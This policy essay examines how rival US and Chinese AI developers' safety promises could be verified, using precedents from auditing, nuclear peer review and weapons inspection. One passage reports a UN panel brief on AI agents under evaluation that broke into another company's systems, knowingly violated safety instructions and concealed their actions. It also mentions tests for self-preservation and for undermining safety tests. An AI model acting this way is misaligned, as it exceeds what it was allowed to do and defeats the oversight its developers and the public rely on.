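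More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board declared that it had obtained complete access. The results, published in May 2023, showed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, including all four of KPMG's. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, so the company's accounts could still have been correct. In November 2023 the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after more than 1,000 people had shared answers to internal training tests.

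The agreement was still in effect at the end of 2025. The PCAOB can withdraw its finding of full access at any time if China obstructs that access, which would restart the two-year period before delisting.

### What the audit-paper deal could offer AI developers

The episode gives some reason for optimism, because American officials read unredacted Chinese records that Beijing had protected for over a decade, then published embarrassing findings, and the arrangement survived. It also suggests a design for AI audits, in which a Chinese accounting firm could examine Moonshot and keep its audit papers in China. American inspectors could then read a sample of those papers in Hong Kong with Chinese officials in the room. They would not need to enter Moonshot's office or access its unpublished models.

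The second check would serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. If it lowered an American reader's estimate that Beijing controlled the Chinese auditor's findings from 80% to 10%, a clean report would raise the reader's belief from 0.70 to 0.89 instead of 0.73. The actual drop might be much smaller, because an auditor under pressure could leave the damaging evidence out of the papers, and inspectors in Hong Kong would struggle to notice a dataset that nobody had recorded.

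In 2022, the United States could also threaten to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. That threat wouldn't work on Moonshot, which has no American listing, and two of its Chinese competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Washington could offer access to chips in return for inspections, if it were willing to supply them. Beijing might ask for equal access to OpenAI's audit papers, whereas the 2022 agreement mainly gave American inspectors access to Chinese ones.

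The most sensitive companies could also avoid the agreement by delisting. Two weeks before it was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A Chinese AI developer with military customers would probably stay out of an audit agreement too, and so might an American one with classified contracts, though these are the developers whose promises the other country would most want to check.

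### Licensing private verifiers

Some American proposals would deal with the accord's gaps by having governments license the auditors. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025 with the backing of the nonprofit Fathom, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. The original version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The bill stalled that year.

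At the federal level, CAISSI would license the auditors under Rep. Obernolte's office's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June.

A license could help American rivals by setting a minimum standard of competence, and it could include the rules on conflicts of interest that the accord lacks. It would also give an auditor more to lose. If an auditor risks only its future AI audits, and lies are rarely discovered, the expected penalty for lying is small. The expected penalty would be much larger if a large accounting firm could also lose its license for other work over a false report, so a license limited to AI audits would deter lying less.

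Legal protection for certified developers, as in the California bill, would instead give developers a stronger reason to seek out the most lenient licensed body, because a certificate would be valuable whatever the certifier had found. The licensing agency would need to check the auditors' work regularly, as the PCAOB does, rather than just approve them once.

An American license would probably make an auditor less acceptable to Chinese developers. It would show that the auditor was competent, but it would also give CAISSI, an agency whose parent department has called Chinese AI "adversary AI", the power to put the auditor out of business. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that an auditor who cleared it too often would have trouble renewing the license. Officials might also require access to the auditor's files as a condition of the license, which would make it hard for the auditor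 to promise confidentiality to a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

The Big Four's Chinese member firms already answer to both the Chinese and American governments. They hold Chinese licenses and register with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board so that they can audit companies listed in the United States. An AI auditor could also hold a license from each country, which would at least show that both governments considered it competent. But either government could threaten to revoke its license over an unwelcome finding. The governments would have to agree beforehand on the grounds for revocation, and a government that revoked a license would have to publish its reasons.

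## Industry-funded bodies and review by competitors

Rival developers could also set up and jointly fund an examiner without waiting for a government to license one. They could staff it with independent experts or, as nuclear power companies do, borrow employees from one another.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry already has a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023), and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It is a nonprofit funded by its members' fees and governed by a board of their representatives. The forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: finding best practices, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information.

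In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information about threats, after the forum had spent a year defining its scope with their experts and lawyers (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks or weapons design. According to the forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared all three kinds by February 2026, and the forum planned to try sharing with non-member developers.

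The forum is not known to have ever judged whether a member kept a safety promise, and none of its three tasks requires it to. It comes closest when a company applies to join. The criteria in a 2024 copy of Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* require applicants to provide evidence that they assess their models' safety, that an assessment can delay or stop a release, and that they support third-party evaluations. That evidence shows that a process exists, but a rival would want to know whether the company has followed it recently.

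No Chinese developer belongs to the forum, though DeepSeek probably has a capable enough model. The forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, and the American institute put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Chinese developers disclose little about safety, so they would find it harder to meet the requirement to publish guidelines for assessing risk. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation of their models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Frontier Model Forum*, a guide for businesses that buy AI. Moonshot, which a White House official has accused of distilling an Anthropic model, could hardly accept the forum as neutral.

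If the American members asked the forum to check their promises to one another, each would want to know whether the others were cheating, but all of them would want the public to believe that nobody was. Such a body would therefore be most credible when it reported privately to its members. American nuclear operators built their own industry body on roughly that principle.

### How American nuclear operators grade one another

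In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year American power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

Roughly every two years, an INPO team of about 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some are INPO staff and others are engineers and operators on loan from other power companies. They watch crews at work, read maintenance records and interview employees, then discuss what they found with the plant's managers. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

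INPO shares the grades with the other companies' chief executives but not with the public. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes an annual closed meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives how every plant had done, while those with failing plants sat among the people whose opinion mattered most in the industry.

Reactor owners have financial reasons, as well as the fear of embarrassment, to take INPO's grades seriously. The mutual company that insures American reactors against damage requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute, now more than $150 million per reactor, if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the damaged plant's liability insurance covers.

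Even so, embarrassment sometimes failed without a regulator's help. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the plant's owner to change its management, and the owner's two top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's private pressure depended on the commission's power to close a plant.

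The commission can read INPO's reports in confidence. When an advocacy group requested some of them under the freedom of information law, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep them secret. Plant managers could therefore speak fairly openly to INPO without expecting their words to become public.

### What the reviews achieved

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. It is hard to tell how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period and companies replaced a good deal of equipment. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members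 to compare.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, during which INPO had reviewed the plant more than once.

Without inspections, an industry safety code may not improve its members' behavior. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspectors and no real penalties. King and Lenox (2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of similar companies outside the program and found that members had improved no faster, and possibly more slowly. The Frontier Model Forum, which shares good practice but does not inspect companies, currently looks more like early Responsible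 Care than like INPO.

### Soviet, American and Chinese reviewers

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators to try something similar across the Cold War divide. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with regional centers in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow. An operator could choose its center, so a Soviet plant did not have to answer to the Atlanta center. WANO began with visits between Soviet-designed and Western plants and moved on to full peer reviews in the early 1990s. When China opened its first commercial reactors that decade, the Daya Bay plant joined through Paris and the Qinshan plant through Tokyo.

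WANO gives its report on a plant to the operator and does not publish it, but members share lessons from accidents and near misses more widely. For two decades, an operator could postpone or decline a review and ignore the advice it received. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, members agreed that every plant should have a review at least once every four years. WANO still can't fine an operator or close a plant.

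WANO is encouraging evidence that engineers from rival states can work inside one another's most sensitive civilian plants. However, it reviews plants to help their operators improve, and no American company's safety measures depended on whether a Soviet plant passed. Two AI developers that had exchanged promises would each need to know whether the other had passed. An American-Chinese body would have to include members from rival states, as WANO does, and tell every member how the others did, as INPO does. Members would find that combination much harder to accept.

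### Which nuclear conditions apply to AI

In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices, so a reviewer from one company could learn everything about another's plant without taking customers from it. But AI developers sell to the same customers, and an OpenAI engineer who saw how Anthropic trains its models would take that knowledge back to OpenAI.

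Competition alone did not undermine the nuclear arrangement, though. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sell power in competitive markets. INPO continued its reviews throughout, and Hausman (2014) found that safety at those plants did not get worse and improved on some measures. But AI developers compete largely through methods they keep secret, unlike power companies, which all sell the same product and don't compete by inventing secret ways to run a reactor.

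Oil companies are a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that offshore drillers create a body like INPO, but warned that companies' fear of revealing secrets to competitors would make it harder to do so. The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety the next year. It uses outside auditors instead of teams drawn from competitors. It is also part of the industry's main lobbying group, although the commission had advised against such a tie.

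AI developers also share less of the harm when one of them fails. A disaster caused by one company's model might bring strict new laws for all of them, which gives them a common interest in preventing it. But customers could also move to a competitor, which might then gain from the disaster. The conflict is sharper if developers have promised to slow down, because one that secretly broke the promise would pull ahead of the companies sending the reviewers. This would give the reviewers a strong reason to look hard and the developer a strong reason to hide things from them.

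Some precautions could limit what peer reviewers learn. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system analyze files that are too sensitive to share directly. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but an engineer borrowed from a competitor for two weeks would go back without one.

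Developers could avoid this by paying for a body with its own permanent staff. Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release, and he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. FINRA is a private body that brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises, and it can fine firms or expel them from the business. Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the idea, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

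FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can risk angering any one of them. An AI body with six members would depend on each of them as heavily as a private auditor depends on a client, unless the law made membership compulsory, as it does for most brokers. Federal supervision, like a federal license, would make the body less acceptable to Moonshot.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

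In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Each gave the other API access and relaxed some of its external safeguards, and both published their results on 27 August, according to *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people misuse them, and abilities that could undermine safety tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini did about as well as its own models, but was more worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of whether models invent facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

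Anthropic's favorable finding on o3 is easier to believe than the same finding from OpenAI would have been, because a competitor has little reason to flatter. The exercise is much weaker evidence that competitors could attest to each other's safety compliance. Neither company was checking whether the other had kept a promise, and neither saw the other's training data, logs or unreleased models. A determined customer could have run similar tests, though without the relaxed safeguards.

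The two companies were also in a dispute about access at the time. Wired reported at the start of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's use of Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, and OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was normal practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, so the companies kept safety testing separate from other uses, at least in principle.

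### Musk's proposal for American and Chinese developers

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wants to make such testing routine. In July 2026 he told The Economist that leading developers should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). According to IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026), he also wanted developers, including Chinese ones, to review one another's models before release and report dangers to the US and Chinese governments.

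Musk gave more detail at a conference in Los Angeles in September. Each developer would give competitors access to its new model through a programming interface so they could run their own tests for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons. If the developer left a problem unfixed, a competitor could publicly call the release unsafe, which Musk expected to create strong legal pressure. He again said that China had to be included.

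When the interviewer asked whether companies would use the tests to steal from one another, Musk answered that logs would reveal any attempt at distillation (李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*). Logs would probably reveal a crude attempt, but a safety test, like distillation, consists of sending a model many difficult requests and recording its replies. A competitor could later train on replies it had collected legitimately. The developer could reduce that risk by running the competitor's tests on its own machines and returning only scores, but the competitor would then have to hand over its tests.

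Musk compared the scheme to American film ratings, which the studios introduced to avoid government censorship. However, the ratings office hires parents from outside the industry to rate films. The comparison is therefore a better argument for an industry-funded body with independent staff than for review by competitors.

Using competitors as reviewers also makes a failing report less informative. In the earlier example, a reader starts out 70% confident that a developer complied. Suppose the reader also thinks there is a 30% chance that the competitor would fail any developer it reviewed. A clean report still raises the reader's confidence to 92%, because a hostile reviewer would not have issued it. A failing report lowers it only to 48%, compared with 13% if the reviewer were known to be honest. This assumes that the two companies have not agreed to go easy on each other. If OpenAI and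 Anthropic reviewed each other every year, each could fear retaliation for a harsh report. Assigning reviewers in a circle, so that no two companies reviewed each other, would reduce that problem.

Peer testing through an interface, like any test of a finished model, would not show what a developer had removed from training or whether the developer was using a stronger model internally.

American reactions to the September proposal were unenthusiastic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people thought fierce competition made it unlikely. A White House official told Curi that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything" and needed to agree among themselves first. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) cites experts who expected no sweeping AI deal from Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, planned for the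 following week.

No Chinese official or developer is publicly known to have responded to the idea of peer testing. The day before Musk's conference appearance, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about calls by Musk and others for a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that stories about threats and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to 中国新闻网's *中方回应马斯克涉华言论* (2026) and, in English, Global Times. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that more testing and third-party audits would burden smaller companies more than the leaders. Peer testing might address part of that complaint, since Chinese developers would be examiners too, but they would gain less from examining American models if they could never see how those models were made.

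### What competition law allows

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing warnings about attacks carries fairly little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Frontier Model Forum says its own system complies with the law.

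A promise to slow down is much riskier under antitrust law because it resembles an agreement to supply less. Developers could not defend it just by arguing that it made people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with their competitor Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI developers would therefore be wise to agree on a minimum level of safety that each could freely exceed.

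A 1982 Supreme Court case shows a legal risk in Musk's idea of letting competitors call a release unsafe. In the early 1970s, an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices served on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and helped draft a society letter that implied a competitor's device was unsafe. His company's salespeople showed the letter to customers, and the Court held the society liable. A forum that passed on one developer's warning about another could face a similar claim if the warning turned out to be false and self-serving.

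Competition law thus gives developers another reason to prefer an independent attestor to a team of competitors. If an attestor reads OpenAI's files and tells Anthropic only whether OpenAI kept a promise, Anthropic learns very little that it could use commercially. But the promise itself could still be illegal. American companies can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge an agreement, and Congress could exempt certain safety agreements. A promise that included Moonshot would also have to satisfy China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which specifically bans agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology, though it allows exemptions for some agreements in the public interest.

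## International organizations as inspectors

A treaty could give an attestor the right to enter buildings in both the United States and China and immunity from both countries' secret orders, neither of which developers can grant by contract. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical plants already have versions of both. They work for organizations that many states, including rivals, own together, and their record shows how far shared ownership makes an inspector neutral.

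### How nuclear inspectors get in

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, members without nuclear weapons must sign an inspection agreement with the agency. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with plant records, take measurements, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

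At first, International Atomic Energy Agency inspections mostly checked what a state chose to declare. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons program in other buildings at the same site. The agency missed the program because it saw too little, not because it favored Iraq. An AAL-1 auditor who relies on a developer's own statements has much the same problem. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency's members drew up an Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. It lets inspectors take environmental samples and visit other locations, usually with a day's notice.

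The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes inspectors to a state by name and nationality, and the state may reject any of them or withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals obstruct the work, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board of 35 states. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. The director general called this disproportionate, but Iran had a legal right to do it.

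If states could reject inspectors under the same rule, an AI inspectorate probably couldn't send American inspectors to Beijing or Chinese inspectors to San Francisco. Most people who know how frontier developers train models come from or work in those two countries, so the remaining team might be acceptable to everyone but not very competent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slightly better rule, because a state must object to an inspector in advance and can't remove anyone from a team after learning that the team is coming.

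A plant inspected by the IAEA neither chooses nor pays its inspectors. Member states share the cost by a formula based mainly on national income, and the United States pays about a quarter. This avoids the auditee-pays problem but gives the United States a good deal of influence.

Courts and police may not search or seize the agency's archives, and its staff have immunity for their official acts. In the United States, a 1945 law protects the archives of international organizations that the president designates, though the president can withdraw the protection. A grand jury therefore normally couldn't subpoena an international inspector's notes on Moonshot.

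Immunity doesn't stop states from spying on international organizations. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that American intelligence had intercepted dozens of calls between the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them with hacking equipment beside the chemical weapons organization's headquarters in The Hague.

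### What the United States and China accept

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to admit inspectors. Each has made a voluntary offer, in which the state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open and the agency picks a few of them to inspect. The state can take facilities off the list. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, partly because companies in West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden them and expose their secrets while their American competitors escaped inspection. AI developers would raise the same complaint about any inspectorate that visited only one side.

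Chemical inspections are a more hopeful precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in 1997, and its treaty has no exemptions for powerful members. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. No member has ever demanded one. The United States weakened the regime when it ratified the treaty. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country.

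The IAEA has at least once resisted the temptation, described in Kydd's models, to overlook a breach to protect its treaty. In 1992 its analysis of North Korean samples contradicted how much plutonium the country said it had made. The agency demanded access to two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### American spies on the Iraq commission

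The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the best-documented case of an international inspectorate that served one member's interests. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had few staff of its own. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them, and intelligence services supplied information and equipment. From 1996, some inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to Iraqi security forces, whom they suspected of moving hidden material before inspections.

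That eavesdropping served the commission's purpose, but American intelligence also ran its own operation. In January 1999, The New York Times reported that American officials had admitted placing spies on the inspection teams. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the technicians who installed the commission's remote cameras had been intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's leaders knowing.

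Most of this evidence comes from unnamed officials, but it is hard to dismiss because they were describing their own government's conduct. It is less clear what the Americans did with the information. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, including the security organizations that protected Saddam Hussein, but nobody has proved that intelligence from the antennas was used to choose those targets. Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies. The complaint was partly true, but it was also self-serving, since Iraq had lied for years about its weapons. Iraq never readmitted the commission after the bombing.

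The same ties had made the commission effective, since borrowed weapons experts and foreign intelligence helped it uncover programs that Iraq denied having. An AI inspectorate would have a similar reason to borrow engineers from American developers or agencies. If those engineers installed logging equipment in a Chinese data center, Moonshot would want to know what else the equipment recorded.

### The removal of the chemical weapons director

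The OPCW's members unanimously reappointed its first director general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2000. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his resignation. A no-confidence motion failed in the executive council in March. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed Bustani in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

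Bustani attributes the campaign to his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the American case for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign, said the reason was Bustani's incompetence. The organization did have serious money problems, partly because members, including the United States, had paid late. In 2003 an international labor tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation.

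Nobody has shown that Bustani's removal changed the result of an inspection, but his successors knew that the largest contributor could remove them. A Chinese reader who remembered this might think there is a 50% chance that the United States controls an international inspectorate when it examines OpenAI. In the earlier worked example, that limits the reader's belief after a clean report to 0.79. If Chinese and American readers each put the chance of control by the other country at 20%, the figure would be 0.86 for both, compared with 0.73 for an American who reads a Chinese institute's report on Moonshot.

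### What the next Iraq inspectorate changed

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA. Its inspectors were UN employees rather than officials on loan, and they came from many more countries. Their salaries came from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN held, so Iraq funded its inspectors but had no say in who they were or whether they were paid.

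Blix also wanted intelligence to flow one way. Governments could tell the commission where to look, but it would not share its findings with them in return. The rule made inspectors less useful to intelligence services, which may have made the services less willing to share what they knew.

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned weapons programs. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search teams later found no stockpiles. An inspectorate with these rules could therefore correctly contradict its most powerful member when the stakes were high, but it could not make that member believe its findings. An American government convinced that Moonshot was cheating might also disbelieve a clean report.

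These reforms dealt with staff, money and intelligence, but they did not protect the director. An AI inspectorate could give its director a single long term and allow dismissal only for proven misconduct and only if both the United States and China consent.

### The UN's scientists

No international organization now has the power to inspect an AI developer. The UN's main AI body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it first met in March 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a July assessment that ranged from the economy to child safety.

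The panel's first brief on a single subject was much closer to an inspector's work. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes a study of how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. An international body thus published an unwelcome finding about a leading American developer within months of the incident. But the panel has no power to demand OpenAI's records, so it couldn't have settled a dispute about what they contained.

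The panel's authority also depends on governments. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that such bodies lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific independence fall out of balance. This balance is harder for an attestor to keep, because a finding against one company affects its home country much more than a general report on AI does.

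A separate group, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, advises the Secretary-General and has considered what an inspectorate might do. Its 2025 brief, which does not state a UN position, lists human audits, records that are hard to falsify, hardware checks, and whistleblower protection. It also describes a simple reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check for that notice before granting access.

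An international body could keep such a register without seeing much secret information. The register would help check a promise about the number or size of training runs, but not a promise to leave cyberattack material out of the training data. The board also points out that developers could evade checks on computing by renting capacity in other countries, so the system would need wide membership.

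### The American position

The United States has opposed giving the UN authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

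The administration has been less hostile to verification. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed using an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons and hoped that the UN would play a constructive role. The administration therefore seems to object mainly to international bodies that write rules for AI. It might be more open to an inspectorate that only checked promises the United States had already made, particularly one outside the UN.

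### China's new organization in Shanghai

China has sponsored its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

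The 37 countries include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists them all in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It reports that WAICO's leadership was still unsettled in August, and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

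Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. A council of all members decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and a secretariat carries out the decisions. The listed functions include training, technical standards, open-source cooperation and matching countries that need AI with those that supply it. They do not include inspection, though the council can set up subsidiary bodies.

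The organization may also take money from corporations if the council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. An American reader would want to know whether Chinese developers were donors before believing a report on one of them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organization a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. His attendance and comment give the organization some legitimacy but do not make it neutral between Washington and Beijing. As with a Chinese institute, Americans could believe a finding that Moonshot had failed an inspection but not that it had passed, and no American developer would be likely to let the organization inspect it.

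### The inspectorate in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design for an AI inspectorate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks AI smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their proposed treaty is meant to prevent such AI, a goal that goes far beyond what most developers have promised. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

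An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that training Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost certainly exceed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need approval and could use only methods on a list that the technical body maintains.

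Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to operate in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so owners of smaller clusters could not easily break the ban in secret. The technical body could monitor the facilities with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. It could also rerun a computation to check that it matched the developer's report.

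Under the draft, neither power would have to rely on the technical body alone. The draft protects each side's satellites and other intelligence gathering, and provides for challenge inspections and interviews with researchers. This is sensible given the history of Iraq, because a state that distrusts the inspectors can compare their report with its own evidence. A private developer has no satellites and would have to rely on its government for such evidence.

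| Body | Status in 2026 | Membership | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | At work since March | 40 experts from all regions | Can study and report, but not demand records |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Published its verification brief in 2025 | Independent scientists | Advice only |
| WAICO | Agreement signed in July; needs three ratifications to take effect | 37 signatory states, including China but not the United States | No inspection among its listed functions |
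| Coalition Technical Body | A proposal by researchers | Would begin with the United States and China | Would inspect chips, computing and training methods |

### Inspecting companies through their governments

Treaties bind states, so holding AI companies to their safety promises through a treaty would also require national law. Countries have applied older treaties to companies this way. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and amendments to the Clean Air Act that applied a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. If a chemical company turns inspectors away, American officials can seek a warrant, and the United States is responsible to the other treaty members for the company's conduct. An AI treaty could work the same way, so a developer could not expel the inspectors as it could expel METR.

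Inspectors have also learned to do their work without exposing commercial secrets. In the early 1980s, the IAEA, six governments and company representatives had to decide how to inspect plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, whose design the owners kept secret. They agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that a plant was not making weapons-grade uranium. The inspectors could look for suspicious changes in the piping without learning how the machines worked inside.

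Nuclear inspections succeeded partly because enriched uranium is a physical substance that inspectors can measure. Chips are also physical, and a treaty body could probably count them without learning how a company trains its models. Checking Moonshot's claim about its training data would reveal much more about its methods, much as taking a centrifuge apart would reveal its design.

An international inspectorate would also normally report to governments and might keep the details confidential. OpenAI could have the most at stake in a report on Moonshot but learn of it only if Washington chose to share it. The treaty would have to give developers the right to see the inspectors' verdict on any promise they were relying on.

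### Whether an inspectorate could start in time

Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention took over a decade to negotiate and more than four years after signature to enter into force. According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the UN scientific panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, it would double between six and eleven times in the time it took to found the IAEA, and inspectors would start work with methods designed for systems that developers no longer built.

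Governments can sometimes move faster. Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria*, an entry in a database of technology policy, dates China's proposal for WAICO to 26 July 2025, less than a year before the signing. UNSCOM's first inspectors reached Iraq about ten weeks after the Security Council resolution, but they went to a defeated country, and the commission moved that quickly by borrowing staff from governments. An AI inspectorate in a hurry might do the same, which would raise the same doubts about whom those people worked for.

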